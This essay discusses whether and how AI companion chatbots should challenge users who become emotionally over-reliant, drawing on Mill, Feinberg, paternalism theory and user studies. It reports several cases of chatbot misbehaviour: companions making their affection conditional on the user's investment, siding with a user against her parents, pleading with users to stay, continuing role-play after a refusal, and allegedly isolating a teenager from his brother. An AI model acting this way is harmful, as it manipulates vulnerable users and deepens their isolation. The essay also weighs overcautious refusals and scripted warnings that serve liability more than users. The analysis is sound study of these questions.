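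The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is an imperfect test of how people react to pushback, because the models differed in many ways. Among the comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one Japanese user had cried all morning over a lost friend, while an English-speaking user complained that the new model reasoned badly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that users blamed the later GPT-5.2's coldness partly on safeguards that discouraged close relationships. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of the GPT generations, disputes in its title that the newer models lost their empathy. Users may have mistaken extra caution, or just an unfamiliar style, for coldness.

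### Users who want a chatbot to challenge them

Some users complain of too little pushback. In the Elon survey, about a third of companion users thought AI agreed with them too much at times. In the Reddit posts that Huang, Stodolska and Sultana studied, several people warned others against taking spiritual or moral questions to ChatGPT because it tells people what they want to hear. These remarks show that people value challenge in principle, but participants in experiments led by Myra Cheng placed more trust in the chatbot that flattered them. People may therefore like the idea of disagreement more than the experience.

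Another Reddit user welcomed pushback that they had asked for. They had been absorbed in chatting with AI for several days, and it had begun to affect their work. They told the chatbot that they needed to get back to work and asked it to hold them to that. The chatbot did so, which made leaving easier, and the user's favourite character became a kind of accountability partner. The user thought this worked only because they had set the limits themselves.

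One account isn't enough to show that this would work for many people, and someone who notices the problem and sets limits may need the least help. But a developer could easily test the idea. In September, the chatbot might ask the student, "Do you want me to say something if you're still here at one in the morning?" If the student agrees, they have less reason to hear the later comment as criticism, because it reminds them of their own plan. If the student says no, that at least suggests an unrequested comment may be unwelcome.

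### Does redirection lead to more contact with people?

Even a user who takes a suggestion well may not act on it. A brief search found no trial that randomly assigned people to receive redirection and then measured their contact with others, although one may exist. Such contact is not hard to measure. Fang and colleagues asked participants about their social lives, as did Guingrich and Graziano, but neither trial tested advice to see a friend.

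The study by Nepal and colleagues can't show how people respond to a redirection either, because its user was simulated and had no sister to call. When a chatbot asks the student, "Could you tell Maya some of this?", the student may call her, ignore the question, or learn not to mention Maya again. No study described here measured how often each happens.

### What seems to make pushback easier to accept

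Ni and Yang propose replacing abrupt refusals with a gradual process, which they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. If a safeguard is triggered later, the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings, says in plain language that a rule may restrict what it can discuss, and offers two to four options, such as drafting a message to someone the user trusts. It then helps the user plan the option they pick. They present this as a hypothesis, and the other evidence supports some parts better than others.

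There is only weak evidence that advance warning reduces distress, though giving it is sensible. The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points after Replika's sudden change and by 13 after the launch of GPT-5, which OpenAI had advertised. But Replika's community centres on intimate relationships and would probably have reacted more strongly anyway. According to Scientific American, users of Soulmate still showed deep grief when it closed, even though they had notice and a chance to say goodbye. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed how these relationships end, so researchers have no well-planned ending to compare with the bad ones.

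The case for having a chatbot explain its limits rests almost entirely on reasoning rather than evidence. Ni and Yang would have it say that the limits come from its design, not from anything about the user. This is true, takes one sentence, and might keep someone from thinking they had said something shameful. But if the chatbot repeated it every time, it would soon become another scripted response.

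Users' accounts give the most support to keeping a steady tone. The person who was crying to an AI character, the user who quit after distancing replies and many of the people who mourned GPT-4o all objected to a familiar voice turning impersonal. These accounts are fairly good evidence of what people complain about, but weaker evidence that the change in tone caused their reactions, because none of these studies gave people the same refusal in a warm voice and a flat one. A chatbot can keep a steady tone while declining to be the student's only confidant.

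Any next step the chatbot suggests has to be one the user can take. One woman in the donated chats, for example, could not afford a therapist. Ni and Yang suggest that the chatbot ask what might make reaching out easier. Suicide prevention training supports asking such a question, but it is still an inference that the question helps when a chatbot asks it.

Ni and Yang's last step would need changing for someone who is over-reliant. In that step, the chatbot tells users they can keep building on their progress when they come back. That may reassure a person in crisis who fears being abandoned, but it gives the student another reason to spend the next evening in the chat. It would be better for the chatbot to end by settling with the student when they will ring their sister, and to let them decide whether to report back.

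## Arguments for and against pushing back

Asking the student when they will ring their sister assumes that a chatbot should involve itself in the student's personal life. The argument that it should has four premises: some users are coming to rely on the chatbot in ways they would not want if they thought about it, the model can recognise these users well enough, challenging them would help, and the developer has a duty to challenge them because its product contributes to the problem. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the replies to those objections support a gentle question much better than they support a refusal.

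### What counts as interference

Critics of pushback may call it paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses the word more strictly, to mean interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you believe it will do them good. A health warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty, since the smoker can still smoke, and asking the student how things are with Maya doesn't either. Locking the student out at midnight for their own good would be paternalistic. On most views, lying to them would be too, for example by saying that Maya misses them when the chatbot has no idea whether she does.

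John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, gave the classic argument against forcing adults to do what is good for them. He thought society could compel someone only to prevent harm to others. But he thought a person's own good justified arguing or pleading with them, and he wished people would point out each other's faults more freely than politeness allowed. Others may even press unwanted advice on someone, as long as "he himself is the final judge". Mill's argument therefore counts against the lockout but not the question. It also explains why the chatbot should drop the subject once the student asks to talk about a film.

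### The case for pushback

Some users clearly end up using chatbots in ways they dislike. The people who spent up to eight hours a day with Claude often called it a problem themselves. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who unintentionally fell in love with an AI character, chatted for hours without breaks, and was astonished to be "so easily emotionally hijacked".

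It is less clear whose reflection should count. The student may defend the late nights now and regret them in a year. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains why, on Feinberg's view, later regret does not justify interfering now with a choice that is voluntary enough. The example is young people who take up smoking because it looks stylish, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't. Kirk and colleagues add that a long relationship with an AI can change both what a person wants and how they judge the AI. After a year of nightly chats, the student would be reflecting with preferences that the chats had helped to form. A year without the chats would also have shaped the student's preferences, so neither version of the student would be a neutral judge.

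Asking the student a question avoids most of this problem because it prompts their present self to reflect and leaves the decision with them. A developer has to decide which self is right only if it wants to override the student's answer.

*Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* gives another reason to ask. Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A choice is less voluntary if the person is misinformed, very upset, drunk, acting under a compulsion or too immature to reason well. He would allow a temporary intervention to find out "whether the choice really is his". If the choice is voluntary, he would let it stand, however foolish. This position is called soft paternalism, while hard paternalism would sometimes override even a fully voluntary choice.

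Shi and colleagues argue that people often drift into getting comfort from an AI. If so, the student may never have decided to rely on it, which is some reason to give them a chance to decide. It doesn't show that anything is wrong with the reliance, because people drift into good friendships in the same way.

The premise that the model can tell who needs a challenge is harder to defend. Mill thought that outsiders who interfere in someone's private life will probably do it wrongly and in the wrong place, because even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. A chatbot has only the text of the conversation to judge from. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) notes that current filters are built to catch overt danger, such as open talk of suicide, and are fairly insensitive to early warning signs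 in how a conversation develops.

But a chatbot needs little certainty to ask a question, and the answer supplies some of the missing knowledge, which is the purpose of Feinberg's temporary intervention. A student who turns down invitations one at a time may not notice that there have been five. A chatbot with a memory may be able to count them, though it can't determine what they mean.

The weakest premise in the case for pushing back is that a challenge would help, because no trial seems to have tested it. Users can also escape pushback easily. Dohnány and colleagues point out that a user who dislikes a chatbot's persona can give it new instructions or start a new conversation.

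Thaler and Sunstein (2003) provide a partial reply in *Libertarian Paternalism*. A cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, and any order affects what people eat. A chatbot likewise has to say something when the student mentions that a party sounded tiring. Agreeing that a quiet night in is fine may influence the student as much as asking about the party would.

This counters the view that agreement is the neutral option, but it doesn't show that a challenge works. Thaler and Sunstein could cite measured effects, such as one study's finding that initial enrolment in a workplace pension rose from 49% to 86% when employees had to opt out instead of opting in. They recommend comparing the costs and benefits of the available designs where possible, but nobody has the equivalent figures for pushback. For now, the best argument for a mild challenge is that it would do little harm if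 it failed.

The developer's duty is also disputable. There is better evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely, and the widower was lonely before he installed one. If a publisher's novels keep someone indoors every evening, the publisher has no duty to talk to them about their friends.

Unlike a novel, however, a chatbot can respond to its user's family arguments. When the parents of one of Chen and Hiniker's participants objected to her going to a concert, her AI companion told her that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. Other companions made their love conditional on the user's investment in the relationship. The four-week UK trial by Kirk and colleagues also showed that a model's manner can cause attachment, whatever state the person was in beforehand. Mill gives a reason that does not depend on proving harm.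 He thought that anyone who encourages another person, by promises or conduct, to rely on them and make plans on that basis takes on obligations that may be overruled but cannot be ignored. A company that advertises a friend who is always there has encouraged this kind of reliance.

These are good reasons to think that developers owe their users something, but their first duty may be to fix whatever in the product encourages over-reliance, before having the model push back. If developers have an obligation because they encouraged users to rely on a companion, that is also a reason not to take it away abruptly.

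### The case against

The simplest objection to pushing back is that adults are entitled to choose their own bonds. They can marry unsuitable partners or devote themselves to difficult horses without having to justify it to a machine. Feinberg warns that adults who are treated like children will eventually become like children. A chatbot that questioned users about every evening they spent at home would, in a small way, be treating them like children.

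Arneson thinks that opponents of paternalism go too far when they allow no exceptions. A seat-belt law and a religious government's rules for every hour of the day both restrict people for their own good, but to very different degrees. If the restriction is slight and the person has a great deal to lose, he considers an absolute ban on interfering "fanaticism". On his view, even someone who found a chatbot's question about friends paternalistic could accept it as an intrusion no greater than a seat-belt law. The freedom to choose one's bonds is a good reason to limit how often and how forcefully a chatbot raises the subject, but a poor reason to rule it out entirely.

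Other users have no better company. One person in the donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Another told her AI companion that it had saved her and helped keep her alive. It had also encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. Telling such people to talk to a friend may only remind them that they don't have one.

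This is a strong objection to generic redirection, but people who say they have "no one else" can mean different things. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may prefer chatbots because they don't risk rejection or have to negotiate anyone else's needs, and that this can hinder their recovery. Someone like that may have a patient cousin they never call. A chatbot could ask whether there is such a person, then help them rehearse the call. If there really is nobody, it should keep them company. Under Sharma and colleagues' distinction, a person who values close friendships and invests in them, but lives too far from others to sustain them, has understood their situation and acted on their values, so the chatbot has no mistake to correct.

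A model also lacks a clinician's knowledge and accountability. Dohnány and colleagues note that the rules for medical software do not cover general chatbots, because these are not sold as medical products. A model also has no licence to lose if it gives bad advice. These are good reasons for it not to diagnose anyone, but asking someone about their drinking or sleep takes no medical training, and friends do it all the time. The lack of accountability is an equally good reason to worry about a chatbot becoming someone's only confidant, so it is also an argument for pushing back.

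Sharma and colleagues raise what may be the deepest objection. They think each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its judgements for theirs, "however well-intentioned" it is. A model that overrates parties can mislead far more people than a friend with the same bias, because it talks to hundreds of millions, including many who are happiest alone.

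Distinguishing means from ends partly answers this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, a weak paternalist corrects only the means people choose, while a strong paternalist also corrects their ends. If the student has said they want to stay close to Maya, the chatbot serves that end by pointing out that they missed her birthday dinner. If another user says they have never wanted many friends, the chatbot can't appeal to a similar goal.

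OpenAI's rule that its models must support users' connection to the wider world goes further, because it applies even to people who want less of that connection. This is a value judgement, though probably one most people share. The model should present it as a preference, not as a finding of psychology. It could say "I'd be sorry to be the only one you talk to", or make the same point without implying regret. But a chatbot that always agreed would also be making a value judgement, because it would favour whatever the user felt at the time.

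Finally, companies may intervene to limit their liability. After lawsuits such as Megan Garcia's, a company has reason to want a record of having warned its users. Such warnings can still help, just as a seat-belt alarm can save lives even if the car maker installed it for fear of being sued. But a company worried about lawsuits will tend to repeat crisis numbers to people who have already declined them and take little interest in an over-reliant student who is never in danger. Changes that reduce use, such as removing the chatbot's pleas to stay when someone says goodnight, are a better sign that a company is concerned for its users.

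### Friend, therapist, bartender or tool

Part of the disagreement is about what a chatbot is supposed to be. People accept remarks from a friend that they would resent from a bartender, and they don't expect a tool to comment at all.

A friend can say "you've been avoiding us" without being asked, because friends have known the person for years, care what happens to them, and risk the friendship if the remark goes badly. A chatbot knows only what the user has typed, risks nothing, and can't help in person. Friends also have needs, so it is right to feel some obligation to them. A chatbot may be as frank as a friend, but it should not claim the user's time as a friend can. Huang and colleagues describe research in which users who believed a chatbot had real emotional needs felt an illusory mutual obligation, much like that in unhealthy relationships between people. The woman who said that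 her companion had saved her also told it that she felt guilty for not spending enough time with it.

A therapist can ask painful questions, name a pattern and plan for the day when the client no longer needs the sessions. Feinberg shows the limits of this kind of authority with the example of Dr. Doe, who refuses to prescribe a harmful drug to Mr. Roe. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, the doctor's medical judgment should prevail. If Roe says he wants to harm himself, it is reasonable to presume that he is not choosing freely until there is good evidence that he is. But if Roe understands the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, medical training does not make the doctor an expert on whether Roe is right.

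A chatbot responding to emotional dependence lacks the doctor's factual advantage. Neither a chatbot nor a doctor can tell the student as a matter of medical fact that four hours a night will make them lose their friends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on chatbots and mental health as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies, so a chatbot that spoke with a doctor's confidence would overstate what is known.

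Mill thought that liquor sellers' interest in encouraging excess was "a real evil" that justified special restrictions on them, but he opposed banning the trade because other customers had legitimate uses for it. That is a fairly good model for regulating companion apps, but it works less well for individual conversations. A bartender serves adults without asking why they drink, but can refuse someone who has plainly had too much. Dependence on a chatbot is harder to judge because it doesn't show within an hour or wear off by morning, as drunkenness does. A customer who is refused a drink can also stay and talk to the bartender, whereas a user loses the conversation itself when a chatbot refuses to continue.

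*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) contrasts tools, which are under clear human control, with companions, which imply a partner who takes part in the relationship and seems to have some autonomy. A programmer fixing a bug at midnight can reasonably expect a tool that does what they want, without questions about friends. Even tools can carry warnings, though. Mill approved of labels on poisons because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that they are dangerous. The comparison with tools no longer holds when a developer makes its software affectionate. In the UK trial, people came to see the warmer versions as relatively more like a friend than a tool, so a company that chooses warmth cannot also claim to be selling only a tool.

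The student may want a tool at six and a friend at midnight, so the chatbot can't rely on a single role to decide what it may say. It has to judge from what they are using it for at the time.

### Four cases

The widower chats with a chatbot every evening and is content. Feinberg lists five considerations for judging whether a risk is reasonable: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how likely the activity is to achieve its goal, how much that goal is worth to the person, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. The widower's children phone on Sundays and he enjoys their calls, so serious harm seems unlikely. The chats reliably give him company, and it is up to him to decide how much that is worth. On some evenings, he may have no other way to get company.

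He might be happier at a bowls club, and if he says he would like to get out more, the chatbot should help him find one. Otherwise it has no reason to push back. In Feinberg's view, even a person whose choice is not fully voluntary should be left alone unless there is good reason to think the choice is dangerous. A shift in his priorities would change the case. Namvarpour and colleagues found that people defined dependence less by how often they used a companion than by what had become secondary to it. If he starts leaving the Sunday call unanswered so that he can finish a chat, the chatbot should ask about it.

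Mill excluded children from his principle, so when a 15-year-old is dropping friends, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who wants to leave the child alone. The chatbot can therefore ask sooner than it would ask an adult, return to the subject more often and refuse romantic role-play altogether. The teenager may still have a good reason for ending the friendships, such as bullying. Feinberg also points out that children who never get to make decisions will not learn how, so the chatbot should help the teenager think about the friendships rather than judge them. It should usually tell a parent only if there are signs of danger.

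The more urgent duty is to avoid making the isolation worse. Shi and colleagues cite Senate testimony by the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the testimony, ChatGPT told him that his brother had met only the version of him that he let his brother see, while it had seen everything and was still there. If that account is right, a later suggestion to talk to his brother would have had to counteract what the chatbot had already told him.

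The third person is an adult who has asked a companion app for a romantic partner. This user knows what they are getting and has chosen it, which the student never quite did. Interrupting the relationship every evening to question it would be disrespectful and probably useless. A general assistant can still decline to act as a romantic partner, since Mill thought nobody is obliged to keep company they would rather avoid, and the user can find a service that offers one.

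Mill's discussion of slavery suggests one limit on what users can ask of a companion chatbot. He thought the law was right not to enforce a contract to become a slave, because the person would be using their freedom to give it up. He also thought that almost any engagement not involving money should leave some way out. A companion should therefore not agree to talk a user out of leaving later, even if the user asks for this in a loving mood. It can refuse without criticizing the romance. A companion should also be able to respect users' refusals before it questions their choices. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a chatbot that continued an intimate role-play after an explicit refusal, and users who had to edit the chatbot's text to restore boundaries they had already set.

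The fourth person is avoiding a relative who has been violent. As with the man whose father used to hit him, what looks like withdrawal is protecting them, and urging them to reconnect could put them in danger. The first premise of the case for pushback is false here because this person is already acting as they would want to on reflection.

The chatbot has heard only one side, but it doesn't need to decide who is right. It can take the fear seriously, avoid pressing for contact, and let the user decide what to call what happened. It can usefully ask whether they are safe tonight and whether anyone they trust knows. If no one does, it makes sense to direct them to a friend or a domestic violence service, but not to the family. An automatic alert could be disastrous, because the emergency contact the user entered two years ago may be the relative they fear.

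### Views in between

These cases suggest that a model's response should depend on both the strength of the evidence and the stakes. Feinberg's later work, as Arneson describes it, similarly holds that a choice has to be "voluntary enough", and that how much is enough depends on how large and how irreversible the harm would be. Someone about to take an overdose has to meet a very high standard before anyone should stand aside, while the standard is much lower for someone spending too many evenings with a chatbot, who can usually change course next month. Slow dependence therefore justifies gentler treatment than acute danger does, even when the evidence for both is equally good. This argument is weaker for a 15-year-old, who may not be able to recover a lost year of friendships so easily.

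Limits that users set in advance avoid much of the argument about autonomy. Thaler and Sunstein describe Save More Tomorrow, a plan in which employees agree to put more into their pensions with each raise and can leave at any time. In the first company to use it, those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. They had chosen to join, so the plan would probably do less for people who don't want to save. The one-in-the-morning reminder would work the same way if the student agreed to it in September.

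A student who asked the chatbot for a reminder may say "Not tonight" when it appears. On Feinberg's view, people have the authority to bind their future selves, which supports holding the student to the request, while Mill's view of engagements supports releasing them from it. A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to remind the student of the request once and then accept the answer. A student who wants something firmer could choose a limit that takes a day to remove, so that they cannot cancel it in the mood it was meant to guard against. The limit should never cut off someone in danger. The app should enforce it, since a model playing a character may fail to do so.

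Perhaps few people would set limits unless asked. A service could require every new user to choose, but Thaler and Sunstein point out that this imposes on people who would rather not choose. Requiring a choice also raised pension enrolment less than automatic enrolment did. A service could instead turn on a late-night reminder by default and make it easy to turn off.

Stricter rules for minors have wide support in law and a clear basis in Mill. Their weakness is the sharp age cutoff. The student's judgement did not change overnight at 18, and a lonely 19-year-old may need more protection than a sociable 16-year-old. Still, a fixed age is easier to apply than assessing each person's maturity, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Developers can make the cutoff less abrupt by letting adults opt in to the same protections.

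The remaining approach is to change the product so that the chatbot needs to push back less often. Shi and colleagues want companies to stop tying emotional conversations to engagement measures such as time spent and return visits. They also propose telling new users that the chatbot may change where they look for support, notifying users when a practical conversation turns emotional, and limiting how much the chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next.

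The proposal on engagement measures is probably the best of these, because it removes a reason to make users dependent and does not require anyone to detect dependence. The warm versions became less appealing during the UK trial, so a developer that trained on ratings from the fourth week would also have less reason to add warmth. A notice that the conversation has become emotional seems riskier, since it could appear just as someone starts to cry. The case for limiting memory is weak, because memory made little difference in that trial, and without it the chatbot could not detect that the student had stopped mentioning Maya.

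Design changes can restrict people too, and Mill and Feinberg disagree about how much restriction is acceptable. Feinberg would let the state use taxes and regulation to make smoking harder or less attractive, as long as it remained legal. Mill thought a tax meant solely to deter drinkers differed from prohibition only in degree. They would disagree in the same way about a compulsory two-hour limit on companion apps. Thaler and Sunstein would look for a design that leaves every option open, such as a chatbot that is moderately warm by default but that adults can make warmer.

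Another objection is that such designs influence people without their knowledge. A chatbot that quietly became duller after midnight might get the student to bed, but the student could not object to a change they didn't know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study of end-of-life care in which telling people about a default, and the reason for it, did not weaken its effect. If the same is true of chatbots, developers would lose little by explaining their designs. The setting could be labeled, "Replies get shorter after midnight to help you stop. You can turn this off."
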